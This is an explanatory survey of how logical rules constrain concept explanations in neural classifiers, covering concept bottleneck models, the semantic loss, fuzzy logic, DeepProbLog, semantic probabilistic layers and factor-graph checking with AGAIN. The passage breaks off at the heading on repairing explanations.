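# Logical Constraints on Concept Explanations in Neural Classifiers

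## What is a concept explanation, and what can a rule say about it?

A neural classifier is a trained network that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers compute the class directly from the raw input, without giving a reason for it. Others first predict properties with human-readable names, such as "has feathers" or "severe fever", and compute the class from those. These properties are called concepts, and the list of concept values that accompanies a class label is a concept explanation.

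A concept explanation can be absurd. *Factor Graph-Based Interpretable Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts "dog" for a tampered image and lists wings and plumage as its reasons. Anyone who knows animals can express this error as a logical formula. A rule, or logical constraint, is such a formula over concepts and class labels, and an explanation either satisfies or breaks it.

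### The concept bottleneck model

The standard design for such classifiers is the concept bottleneck model (CBM). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older idea under this name. Versions from 2009, for recognising faces and animals, had fallen behind networks that learned the label directly in accuracy, and the 2020 paper showed that modern networks could close most of the gap. The paper's main example is a radiologist using a model to help grade a knee x-ray for arthritis. She may want to know whether the model found a bone spur and whether its grade would change without one.

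A CBM has two parts. The concept predictor g maps the input x to a list of concept values, ĉ = g(x), and the task predictor f maps that list to the label, ŷ = f(ĉ). The label depends on the input only through ĉ, hence "bottleneck". Training requires examples that carry both the true concepts c and the true label y, while prediction requires only x. Two losses guide the training. The concept loss L_C measures the gap between predicted and true concepts, summed over the concepts, and the task loss L_Y measures the gap between predicted and true labels. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of minimising them:

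- Independent training fits g to the true concepts and, separately, fits f on the true concepts paired with labels. At prediction time f receives g's imperfect output, which differs from the data it learned from.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f on g's predictions, so that f can adapt to g's usual errors.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_Y + λL_C, where the number λ sets how much the concepts count. The concepts can then drift from their annotated meaning wherever drift helps the label.

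The joint model approaches an ordinary classifier as λ goes to zero and the sequential model as λ goes to infinity. Koh and colleagues measured the following errors on photographs of 200 bird species and on knee x-rays.

| Training | Birds: wrong species | Birds: average concept error | Knees: error in grade (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
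| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary classifier, no concepts | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

Using concepts did not reduce performance on the x-rays, but on the birds it lowered the joint model's accuracy by about two points and that of the other two models by more than six.

The bottleneck also lets a person intervene by replacing a predicted concept value, after which the model recomputes the label. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by copying in the annotated values. Correcting two concepts on the x-rays cut the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independently trained models were the most accurate once all concepts were correct, as expected, since their task predictors had learned from true concepts. A joint model with λ = 0.01 became slightly worse when given the true values, because its own concepts no longer matched the annotated ones. An intervention changes a number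 inside the model, so it shows how the predicted grade depends on the predicted bone spur, but not whether removing the spur would help the patient.

The benefit of correcting concepts depends heavily on which concepts a person corrects and how accurately. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites a selection policy that halves the label error after 12 interventions on average, compared with 43 for random selection. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses a synthetic benchmark with a decision task about robots, in which at most one uncertain concept is corrected per robot. A concept bottleneck model's accuracy was 84.5% without corrections, 91.8% with perfect corrections, and 83.9% with corrections from a language model.

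*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) distinguishes soft CBMs, which pass probabilities such as 0.7 to the task predictor, from hard CBMs, which pass only zeros and ones. Soft CBMs usually predict the label better, partly because their probabilities carry information about the class beyond the named concepts, which is called leakage.

The standard CBM, soft or hard, predicts each concept independently of the others given the input, so the probability of a list of concepts is the product of their individual probabilities. Park (2026) points out in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* that a black crown on a bird usually comes with a black throat, yet correcting the crown prediction in such a model leaves the throat prediction unchanged. Havasi and colleagues note that such a model also cannot represent the fact that fur and scales exclude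 each other, so it gives some probability to an animal with both.

### What a linear task predictor leaves out

The task predictor in Koh and colleagues' bird model is a single linear layer, and Park still uses one in 2026. It computes a score b + w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. A person can read the weights directly, and a large positive weight from "feathers" to "bird" means that feathers count heavily in favour of "bird".

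The weights alone do not show how the concepts combine. Suppose two concepts each have a weight of 1, and the model assigns the class when the score is above zero. If b is −0.5, either concept is enough, so the model computes "or". If b is −1.5, both are required, so it computes "and". A person can work this out on paper for two concepts, but there is no short formula to find for 112 concepts and 200 competing classes.

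A linear task predictor cannot represent some combinations of concepts. Suppose that a class requires exactly one of two concepts. The score must then be positive for (1,0) and (0,1), so the sum of those two scores, 2b + w₁ + w₂, is positive. The score must also be negative for (0,0) and (1,1), but those two scores have the same sum, which would then have to be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. A task predictor with more layers can represent such a class, but the combination is then hard to read from its weights. Koh and colleagues used three layers for the x-rays. When they switched to a linear layer, accuracy before intervention stayed about the same, but interventions helped less, a difference they could not explain.

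A linear layer also runs in one direction only, from concepts to class. It contains no term that ties feathers to fur.

### Kinds of rule

A class–concept rule relates a concept to a class label, as in "bird if and only if feathers". A concept–concept rule relates concepts to one another, as in "feathers or fur, but not both". Li and colleagues build both kinds of rule from two logical operations. Coexistence (A ⇔ B, "A if and only if B") is true when A and B have the same value. Exclusion (A ⊕ B, "A exclusive-or B") is true when their values differ.

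Both operations are stricter than they may sound. "Bird ⇔ feathers" rules out both a bird without feathers and a feathered animal that is not a bird. The one-way rule "if bird, then feathers" rules out only the first. "Feathers ⊕ fur" requires exactly one of the two, so a frog, which has neither, violates it. A rule that only forbids having both would allow the frog.

Rules can also be hard or weighted. A hard rule allows no exceptions, so a model that enforces it gives every violation zero probability. A weighted rule has a number that reflects how much confidence it deserves, between 0 and 1 in Li and colleagues' system. There, each satisfied rule adds its weight to an explanation's score and a broken rule adds nothing, so an explanation can break a weak rule and still score well. They use weights because explanations rarely satisfy every rule, even on clean inputs.

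Suppose a network gives feathers a probability of 0.7 and fur a probability of 0.6, and labels the image "bird". The rules are "feathers or fur, not both" (the exclusion rule) and "bird if and only if feathers" (the bird rule). The usual way to turn the probabilities into an explanation is to include every concept above 0.5. This explanation would include both feathers and fur, which breaks the exclusion rule. The table lists all four possible explanations, with their probabilities when the network treats the two concepts as independent.

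| Feathers | Fur | Probability | Exclusion rule | Bird rule, given the label "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.42 | broken | satisfied |
| on | off | 0.28 | satisfied | satisfied |
| off | on | 0.18 | satisfied | broken |
| off | off | 0.12 | broken | broken |

Given the label "bird", only "feathers, no fur" satisfies both rules. A network that treats the concepts as independent gives its highest probability to a combination that the rules forbid. The threshold picks the most probable combination, so it does not cause the error.

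Consistency means that the predicted concepts and label agree with the rules. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, list it first among the properties they want from such classifiers when these return sets of candidate answers. Consistency doesn't depend on the image, so a consistent prediction can still be wrong. If the photograph shows a cat, "feathers, no fur, bird" is consistent with the rules even though both concepts and the label are wrong.

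### Where a rule can act

Researchers add rules to networks for several reasons. The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) names three: better performance, learning from less data, and guaranteed compliance with what is already known. Which of these a rule can deliver depends in large part on where in the model it acts. There are four places:

1. The training loss. An extra term penalises the network during training for outputs that conflict with the rule, as in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017). In the example, the two rows that satisfy the exclusion rule have a joint probability of 0.46, and training would push that figure up. After training nothing enforces the rule, and a new image can still break it.
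2. The output layer. The last layer of the network takes a form that cannot produce a forbidden combination. It could return feathers alone or fur alone for the example, never both.
3. The task predictor. A fixed rule takes the place of the learned function f. With the bird rule in that position, the probability of "bird" is the probability of feathers, 0.7, and the label cannot contradict the feathers. The concepts can still contradict each other.
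4. A check at prediction time. The trained network stays as it is, and a separate procedure compares its concepts and label with the rules and repairs what breaks them. Li and colleagues do this with a factor graph, a graph that scores each joint assignment of concepts and labels.

A rule in the task predictor can be strict or lenient. Bortolotti and colleagues contrast DeepProbLog, a programming language that assigns zero probability to labels that violate the rule, with Logic Tensor Networks, which score each label by how well it satisfies the rule.

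### Three recurring datasets

Much of the evidence on rules and concepts comes from a few datasets, and their construction affects what the results mean.

Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, annotated for 312 binary attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. According to Koh and colleagues, each annotation came from a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds, and the workers often disagreed. For example, one would record a red belly and another a rufous (reddish-brown) belly for the same species. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112 concepts.

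The vote gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels, even if one shows a juvenile with different plumage or a bird whose belly is out of sight. A network could therefore predict every concept correctly by recognising the species and reproducing its list of attributes, without using any visual evidence from the belly. The published error rates give some reason to suspect this. If errors were independent, an average error of 3.4% per concept would leave only about 2% of photographs with all 112 concepts right. Havasi and colleagues, who replicated the set-up, measured 48% for the soft model with independent training. So the errors cluster, as they would if the network recognised species first, although a mix of easy and hard photographs would also produce some clustering.

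CUB also supplies the most rules of any dataset that Li and colleagues use, with 11,300 class–concept rules and 3,763 concept–concept rules. They derive the rules from scores between 0 and 100 for how strongly each attribute goes with each species. A score near 100 yields a coexistence rule and a score near 0 an exclusion rule, while pairs of concepts with strongly correlated scores yield the concept–concept rules. They credit the scores to bird experts, which seems inconsistent with Koh and colleagues' account of the crowdworkers. Every retained concept occurs in at least ten species, so a rule of the form "this species if and only if black wings" is strictly false for every concept and can only work on CUB as a weighted rule.

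*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced MNIST addition. Each input is a pair of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the label is the sum of the two digits, from 0 to 18. The concepts are the digits, and the rule is ordinary addition, which serves as the task predictor. To find the probability of the sum 8, the program multiplies the two digit probabilities for each pair that adds up to 8 (0 and 8, 1 and 7, and so on up to 8 and 0) and adds the nine products. The training data contain no digit labels, so the network must learn to recognize each digit from sums alone, although a sum such as 8 is compatible with nine different pairs. Li and colleagues' Synthetic-MNIST is a separate dataset that joins four different digits into one image, assigns the image to one of 12 invented classes, and includes concept labels.

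The medical dataset draws on MIMIC-III, a public database of critical-care records. Hospitals use early warning scores (EWS) to spot patients who are getting worse. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) explains that such a score assigns points for each vital sign outside its normal range, and a higher total indicates greater risk. Havasi and colleagues turned predicting this score into a concept task with 17,289 patients, 796,250 time steps, 13 input features and 22 concepts. The label is the score, from 0 to 15. Severe hypotension (very low blood pressure) adds three points, for example, and a mild fever adds one. MIMIC-III has no concept annotations, so they defined the concepts synthetically from five vital signs.

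The concepts here fully determine the label, so any errors must come from predicting the concepts. The best model in Havasi and colleagues' comparison got the exact score right only 48.5% of the time. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a much simpler version of the task, with five concepts, one for each vital sign, and a yes-or-no label for whether at least two vital signs are beyond their thresholds. Li and colleagues keep the 22 concepts and 16 classes but list 15 input features. Results on "MIMIC-III EWS" are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same version.

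## How can a rule be built into a network's training or its output layer?

A network learns by gradient descent, computing a loss for its current predictions and then changing each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This only works if a small change in the weights changes the loss. But a logical formula is either true or false, and a small change in the weights rarely switches it from one to the other. With the earlier example's probabilities of 0.7 for feathers and 0.6 for fur, the explanation includes both concepts and breaks the rule "feathers or fur, but not both". It still breaks the rule if fur falls to 0.59. A loss based only on whether the rule holds has zero slope here, so the network learns nothing from the violation.

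Researchers therefore replace the true-or-false value with a number between 0 and 1. Probabilistic methods use the probability that the formula is true. Fuzzy methods treat each prediction as a degree of truth and define "and", "or" and "not" for such degrees.

### The semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues took the probabilistic route in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*. Imagine switching each concept on or off at random, independently of the others, with the probability that the network predicts for it. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the result satisfies the rule:

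L = −log Σ_c Πᵢ P(cᵢ)

The sum runs over every list of concept values c that satisfies the rule. P(cᵢ) is the predicted probability pᵢ if concept i is on, and 1 − pᵢ if it is off. In the example, the two lists that satisfy the exclusion rule together have a probability of 0.46, so the loss is −log 0.46 = 0.78. The loss is zero when the probability of satisfying the rule is 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

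With p for feathers and q for fur, the probability of satisfying the rule is p + q − 2pq. Its slope is 1 − 2q = −0.2 for feathers and 1 − 2p = −0.4 for fur. Both slopes are negative, so training to raise this probability at first lowers both feathers and fur, but lowers fur twice as strongly. Once fur drops below 0.5, the slope for feathers turns positive, and feathers rises until the network settles near "feathers, no fur". The rule has strengthened the network's existing preference, and would do the same if the photograph showed a cat. Developers therefore multiply the semantic loss by a weight they choose and add it to the ordinary loss.

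Xu and colleagues derive the semantic loss from a set of axioms. One requires that a stricter rule never has a lower loss, so logically equivalent rules must have the same loss. Another requires that a rule stating the value of a single concept acts like an ordinary training label. The semantic loss is the only function that satisfies all the axioms, up to a constant factor. It assumes that the concepts are independent given the input. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) note in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* that this assumption prevents a model from correctly representing its uncertainty about combinations of concepts.

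The sum inside the logarithm is a weighted model count. A "model" here is an assignment that satisfies the formula, and its weight is its probability. Listing the assignments is easy for two concepts, but the 112 concepts of the CUB bird dataset have about 5 × 10³³ assignments, too many to list. Xu and colleagues instead compile the formula into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates, then replace each "and" with multiplication and each "or" with addition.

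This replacement gives the right answer only for circuits of a certain form. In "(feathers and not fur) or (fur and not feathers)", the two sides of the "or" can never both be true, so their probabilities add. Each "and" joins two different concepts, so their probabilities multiply. The result is 0.46, which is correct. The equivalent formula "(feathers or fur) and (not feathers or not fur)" has neither property, and the same replacement gives 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. Once a suitable circuit exists, computing the loss and its slopes takes time proportional to the circuit's size. Finding the circuit takes the most computation, and for some formulas it is provably hard.

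One of the paper's experiments used the handwritten digits of MNIST with only 100 labelled images. The rule was that each image belongs to exactly one class, and it applied to the unlabelled images too. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. A penalty on undecided predictions, without any logical rule, reached 96.3%, so most of the gain came from pushing the network towards decisive predictions. When all the labels were available, the rule made no significant difference.

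In a harder test, the network had to find the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid, with one output for each edge. The rule required the chosen edges to form a path between the two points. The share of outputs that formed such a path rose from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share of entirely correct paths rose from 5.6% to 28.5%. Accuracy on single edges fell from 85.9% to 83.1%.

### Fuzzy logic

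Logic Tensor Networks are the best-known fuzzy system. In *Logic Tensor Networks*, Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) describe a language for writing rules with variables, such as "for every x, if x is a bird then x has feathers". A network computes a degree of truth for each basic statement, and arithmetic operations combine these into a degree of truth for the rule, which training then maximises.

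Several sets of operations agree with ordinary logic when every input is 0 or 1 but give different results for values in between. The three below all define "not a" as 1 − a. The last two columns apply them to two logically equivalent forms of the exclusion rule.

| Fuzzy logic | a and b | a or b | "(feathers and not fur) or (fur and not feathers)" | "(feathers or fur) and (not feathers or not fur)" |
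|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

None of these values is the probability, 0.46. A worse problem is that the rule's Łukasiewicz truth value is 0.1 or 0.7 depending on how the rule is written. Xu and colleagues had this problem when they tried a fuzzy version of their "exactly one class" rule as a baseline. One way of writing the rule had a truth value of 1 for every input, and another always stayed within 0.01 of 1, so the network could learn nothing from either.

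The choice of operations also affects learning, because each passes on slopes differently. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) compared them on MNIST addition, where the network learns digits from their sums. Digit accuracy was 91.7% with the product operations, 87.5% with Łukasiewicz and 82.9% with Gödel. The Gödel "and" passes a slope only to its smallest input, so most of the network's outputs receive no correction. The Łukasiewicz "and" passes no slope when its inputs add up to less than 1, as with "fur and not feathers" in the example (0.6 + 0.3). Badreddine and colleagues also choose the product operations, with small adjustments to keep the slopes from vanishing or exploding at the extremes.

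Despite this loss of precision, fuzzy logic is attractive for larger problems because it needs only a few arithmetic steps for each connective and no compilation. Kilicdere, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification*, use a fuzzy loss to tie fine labels such as "maple" to coarse ones such as "tree". On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the consistency between the two levels was 0.974 to 0.979, with a fine-label accuracy of about 0.860. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, consistency exceeded 0.990 and accuracy rose from 0.790 to as much as 0.851. The fuzzy rule may not be the only cause of these results, because the model also represents uncertainty by sets of labels. The rule constrains only labels, and the model has no concepts.

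### Satisfying a rule by making its premise false

In logic, "if A, then B" means "not A, or B". The rule "if bird, then feathers" therefore holds for every image that the network does not label as a bird, so a network can always satisfy it by never predicting "bird". Li, Liu and colleagues call this shortcut satisfaction in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024).

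Gradient descent often satisfies a rule by lowering the probability of its premise rather than raising that of its conclusion. If the premise has probability a and the conclusion has probability b, the rule holds with probability 1 − a + ab. Raising b improves this at a rate of a, while lowering a improves it at a rate of 1 − b. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.1, the rate is 0.9 for lowering the premise and only 0.5 for raising the conclusion, and the latter shrinks further as the premise falls. With the Łukasiewicz version of "if, then", the two rates are equal, according to *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020).

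Li, Liu and colleagues demonstrated the problem on MNIST. They removed the labels of all the 6s and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it becomes a 9 when turned by 180 degrees. Takemura and Inoue later ran a similar experiment with more methods. The table gives the results for test images of a 6, with the 2024 figure first and the 2026 figure second.

| Method | Rotated 6 not read as a 9 (premise false) | 6 recognised (conclusion true) |
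|---|---|---|
| No rule | 27.4% / 33.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Semantic loss | 97.0% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| DeepProbLog | 78.0% / 93.7% | 0% / 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | – / 99.6% | – / 7.8% |
| Li, Liu and colleagues' method | 49.7% / 96.9% | 97.7% / 0% |
| DeepStochLog | – / 35.0% | – / 97.7% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | – / 77.7% | – / 92.3% |

Without the rule, the network classified most rotated 6s as 9s, which is the starting point the rule requires. Training with the semantic loss removed that ability and taught the network nothing about 6s. Although the rule is true, adding it also lowered overall digit accuracy, from 89.4% to 85.5% in the first experiment and from 88.4% to 76.1% in the second.

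*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) argues that lowering the premise is often the right correction, so training should not be forbidden from doing it. If a network given a picture of a fish scores "bird" at 0.3 and "feathers" at 0.1, training should lower the bird score rather than raise the feathers score. The Gödel version of "if, then" never changes the premise, which is why the paper judges it a poor performer.

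Badreddine and colleagues offer a way to leave out cases where a rule's premise is false. In their example, the premise has truth values of 0, 1 and 1 in three cases, and the conclusion has values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. The ordinary rule has an average truth value of 0.83 because the first case counts as fully satisfied. A "guarded" rule skips that case and averages 0.75. The guard must be a condition with a definite yes-or-no answer, such as one based on a recorded age, so it doesn't help when the network itself must predict the premise.

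Li, Liu and colleagues instead attach an adjustable weight to each part of "not A, or B". The loss for the rule is the weighted sum of the losses for its parts, and training adjusts the weights along with the network. As long as "B" keeps some weight, training still pushes the network to make "B" true. In their experiment the network recognised 97.7% of the unlabelled 6s. Takemura and Inoue found 0% for the same method, using 10,000 training examples and five passes through them, and it is unclear whether the shorter training explains the difference. The method's mathematics does allow it to fail, because once the weights have converged, all the weight goes to whichever part has the lowest loss, and "not A" has zero loss when A is false.

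The 2026 paper's method encodes the rules as a matrix in which each network output corresponds to one logical statement. It did well on the 6s but recognised only 65.6% of the 9s when those were the unlabelled digit. Takemura and Inoue attribute its success partly to this one-to-one correspondence. They concede that NeurASP, which also has that property, recognised no 6s, while DeepStochLog, which uses probabilistic grammars, succeeded without it. Some methods therefore avoid the shortcut on this task, but the reason is not settled.

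### Rules in the output

A rule can also remain part of the model when the model makes predictions. DeepProbLog uses a logic program to derive the label from the concepts. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) defines the program's probabilities through possible worlds. Each world sets every uncertain fact to true or false, and the rules determine everything else. In one of the paper's examples, a burglary has probability 0.1, an earthquake 0.2, Mary hearing the alarm 0.5 and John hearing it 0.4. The world with a burglary and no earthquake, in which only Mary hears the alarm, has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.024. In that world, the rules imply that the alarm goes off and that Mary calls.

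For the animal example, the program needs only the line "bird if feathers". Whatever a logic program cannot derive counts as false, so this line has the effect of "bird if and only if feathers". The worlds are the four combinations of feathers and fur. "Bird" is true in the two with feathers, so it has the same probability as feathers, 0.7. Of that 0.7, 0.42 comes from the world with both feathers and fur, which the program as written does not rule out.

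DeepProbLog learns by raising the probability of the correct label. That probability is again a weighted model count, taken over the worlds in which the rules yield the label. For a rule without variables, the training loss is therefore the semantic loss of the formula "the label is y". This is consistent with the two methods' similar results on the unlabelled 6s. In Takemura and Inoue's version of that test, DeepProbLog classified 87.2% of all digits correctly but none of the 6s. Unlike the semantic loss, DeepProbLog allows rules with variables. Manhaeve and colleagues point out that a program trained on sums of single digits can add longer numbers without further training.

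C-HMCNN, a network by Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, handles only rules in which a class implies its superclass, as "cat" implies "animal". Its last layer sets each class's score to the highest score among that class and its subclasses. If the network gives "cat" 0.8 and "animal" 0.6, the layer raises "animal" to 0.8. "Cat" therefore cannot appear without "animal", whatever threshold the user picks. The operation takes very little computation, but it cannot express "feathers or fur, but not both".

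Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, present an output layer that accepts any formula without variables. The layer multiplies the network's probability for each combination of outputs by 1 if the combination satisfies the rule and by 0 if it doesn't, then divides by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

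Here q is the network's distribution, c is the 1 or 0, and Z is the total probability that remains. In the example Z is 0.46, the number inside the semantic loss. "Feathers, no fur" rises from 0.28 to 0.28 / 0.46 = 0.61, and "fur, no feathers" from 0.18 to 0.39. The other two combinations drop to zero. The layer adds no evidence about the image, since the ratio between the two remaining combinations stays the same. If the photograph shows a cat, the layer makes the model more confident in a wrong answer.

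The layer can also start from a richer q than a product of independent probabilities. Both q and c are circuits, and if they split up the variables in the same way, computing Z takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. Ahmed and colleagues can find the most probable output exactly only for some circuits, and they approximate it for the rest.

On the grid task the layer produced 37.6% entirely correct paths, and all its outputs were valid paths. The semantic loss, which they trained again for comparison, reached 28.5% and 75.2%. A larger task asked for the cheapest route across a map from the video game Warcraft II:

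| Warcraft routes | Entire route correct | Valid route | Single positions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 55.0% | 56.9% | 97.7% |
| Semantic loss | 59.4% | 61.2% | 97.7% |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 78.2% | 100% | 96.3% |

They also compared the layer with C-HMCNN on 12 datasets with class hierarchies, where both are always consistent. The layer predicted the complete set of labels correctly more often on 11 datasets and about equally often on the other. On images of microscopic algae, for instance, it did so 58.7% of the time, compared with 48.2% for C-HMCNN. C-HMCNN predicted slightly more individual labels correctly on most of the datasets.

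### What each method guarantees and costs

| Method | What a rule can tie together | Guarantee for a new input | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | Any outputs, whether concepts or labels | None | Compiling the rule |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Any outputs, also through rules with variables | None; violations only score lower | Arithmetic for every connective and case |
| DeepProbLog | Labels to concepts | The label follows from the concepts | Compiling the program |
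| C-HMCNN | Classes to their superclasses | No class without its superclass | One maximum per class |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | Any outputs | Every possible output satisfies the rule | Compiling the rule, then multiplying circuits |

Researchers disagree about whether guaranteeing that outputs follow the rules reduces accuracy. Kilicdere and colleagues write that architectures with full consistency often do worse than the same network without rules. The Warcraft results suggest that the effect depends partly on how accuracy is measured. The layer with the guarantee was far better at getting the whole route right and slightly worse at single positions. For a concept explanation, getting the whole output right seems closer to what a reader needs, since one absurd concept can discredit the whole list.

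These experiments differ from concept explanation, however, because the outputs were edges, positions and classes, and the semantic probabilistic layer was given the correct value of every output during training. Training it the same way on concepts would require concept labels. According to Bortolotti and colleagues, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks usually train without concept labels and rely on the task labels and the rules to shape the concepts.

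The other limit is scale. MultiplexNet, an earlier output layer with a guarantee, needs the rule as an explicit list of alternatives, which Ahmed and colleagues put at trillions of entries for their routes. Compiled circuits avoid the list by sharing work between alternatives, but this doesn't always reduce the work enough. Li, Liu and colleagues left the semantic loss and DeepProbLog out of three of their four tasks because they judged both methods intractable there. That judgement looks too strong for one of the three, recognising handwritten formulas, because the rule only forbids adjacent arithmetic operators, and rules that link each symbol to its neighbours compile efficiently.

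Recent work tries to reduce this computation in different ways. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) uses a logic oracle to guide inference in DeepProbLog programs. Guidance can save work because part of an assignment often determines the result. For example, if the first digit is a 9, no second digit gives a sum of 8, so there is no need to try all ten. Takemura and Inoue store all their rules in one matrix, whose size is roughly the number of rules times twice the number of logical statements. They have tested it only on digits and list scaling up as future work.

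Larger rule sets also create a problem that faster computation would not solve. On CUB, rules such as "this species if and only if black wings" work only when weighted, because several species share each attribute. Each photograph has only one label, so a layer that strictly enforced two such rules for the same attribute would give both species zero probability.

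## How does a factor graph find and repair an explanation that breaks the rules?

A factor graph can hold rules that contradict each other, because it ranks explanations by the total weight of the rules they satisfy. It can also work alongside a network that is already trained. AGAIN, a system designed by Li and colleagues, uses a factor graph this way to check a concept bottleneck model's explanation at prediction time and repair it if it breaks the rules too badly. AGAIN is designed for perturbed inputs, which someone has altered slightly to mislead the model.

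### Factor graphs and Markov logic

A factor graph has variable nodes, which stand for the quantities of interest (here the concepts and class labels), and factor nodes. Each factor node stands for a function that takes a few of the variables and returns a number, and edges connect it to those variables. In the animal example, the factor for "feathers or fur, not both" (the exclusion rule) connects to feathers and fur, and the factor for "bird if and only if feathers" (the bird rule) connects to bird and feathers. A change to feathers can therefore affect both rules, while a change to fur can affect only the exclusion rule.

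The graph also defines a probability for every joint assignment of values to the variables. To find it, multiply the values of all the factors and divide by Z, the sum of these products over every possible assignment. Domingos and Lowd (2019), in *Unifying Logical and Statistical AI with Markov Logic*, define a Markov network by the same product. Its graph leaves out the factor nodes and connects variables directly if they share a factor. If each factor checks whether some condition fᵢ holds (1 if so, 0 if not) and has a weight wᵢ, the probability is

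P(x) = exp(Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ(x)) / Z

Markov logic uses logical formulas as the conditions. In *Markov Logic Networks*, Richardson and Domingos define a Markov logic network as a set of formulas, each paired with a weight. The formulas can contain variables, as in "for every x, if x smokes, then x gets cancer". Given a list of people, this formula yields one factor per person, all with the same weight.

In their example, the smoking rule has a weight of 1.5. With one person and only this rule, there are four possible worlds. The three that satisfy the rule each score e^1.5 = 4.48, and the one that breaks it, in which the person smokes but has no cancer, scores 1. The scores sum to Z = 14.4, so the world that breaks the rule has a probability of 0.07 and each of the others 0.31. The probability that a smoker has cancer is 4.48 / 5.48 = 0.82. As the weight grows, this probability approaches 1 and the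 rule approaches a hard constraint.

In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so one bad rule can ruin a whole rule set. Markov logic instead weighs contradictory rules against each other. This is useful because, as Richardson and Domingos point out, interesting formulas that are always true are very hard to find in most fields.

The drawback is that Z is hard to compute, because each added concept doubles the number of assignments. Domingos and Lowd note that exact computation is usually intractable when a graph has many variables and loops, so most applications rely on sampling or other approximations.

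### Scoring an explanation

AGAIN starts with an ordinary concept bottleneck model. It switches each concept on if its predicted probability is above 0.5 and off otherwise. It also sets the predicted label to 1 and all other labels to 0. Each rule is a factor ψᵢ, which equals 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it doesn't, with a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. The probability of a list of concepts given the label is then

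P(concepts | label) = exp(Σᵢ wᵢψᵢ) / Σ exp(Σᵢ wᵢψᵢ)

where the outer sum in the denominator runs over every possible list of concepts. Suppose that the model labels an image "bird" with feathers at 0.7 and fur at 0.6, and that both rules have a weight of 0.9.

| Feathers | Fur | Satisfied weight | Score | Probability given "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.21 |
| on | off | 1.8 | 6.05 | 0.51 |
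| off | on | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.21 |
| off | off | 0 | 1 | 0.08 |

These scores don't depend on the network's own probabilities, 0.7 and 0.6. Once the model has switched fur on, the graph treats a probability of 0.51 the same as 0.99.

### The threshold test

AGAIN divides an explanation's probability by the highest probability that any list of concepts has with the same label. It accepts the explanation if the result is more than a threshold ∂, which Li and colleagues set to 0.9. In the example, the highest probability is 0.51, so an explanation needs a probability of more than 0.45. The model's explanation, "feathers and fur", has a probability of 0.21, so AGAIN flags it.

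Both probabilities in this test have the same denominator, so it cancels when one is divided by the other:

P / P_max = exp(−(W_max − W))

W is the total weight of the rules that the explanation satisfies, and W_max is the highest total that any list of concepts can reach with that label. The test therefore doesn't require the sum over all lists. If some list satisfies every rule, W_max − W is the total weight of the broken rules, and the explanation passes only if this total is below −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. An explanation that breaks one rule with a weight of 0.9 fails because its ratio is e^(−0.9), or about 0.41.

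This is stricter than the paper's description, which allows an explanation to violate some low-weight rules. The limit of 0.105 applies to the total weight of the broken rules, so it stays the same even in the graph for the CUB bird dataset, which has 15,063 rules. For an explanation that breaks a single rule with a weight of 0.9 to pass, ∂ would have to be below 0.41.

If the rules conflict, W_max is the weight of the best compromise, and finding it can require searching a very large number of lists. Li and colleagues build their graph with pracmln, a Markov logic toolkit, but don't explain how they find W_max.

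### The repair

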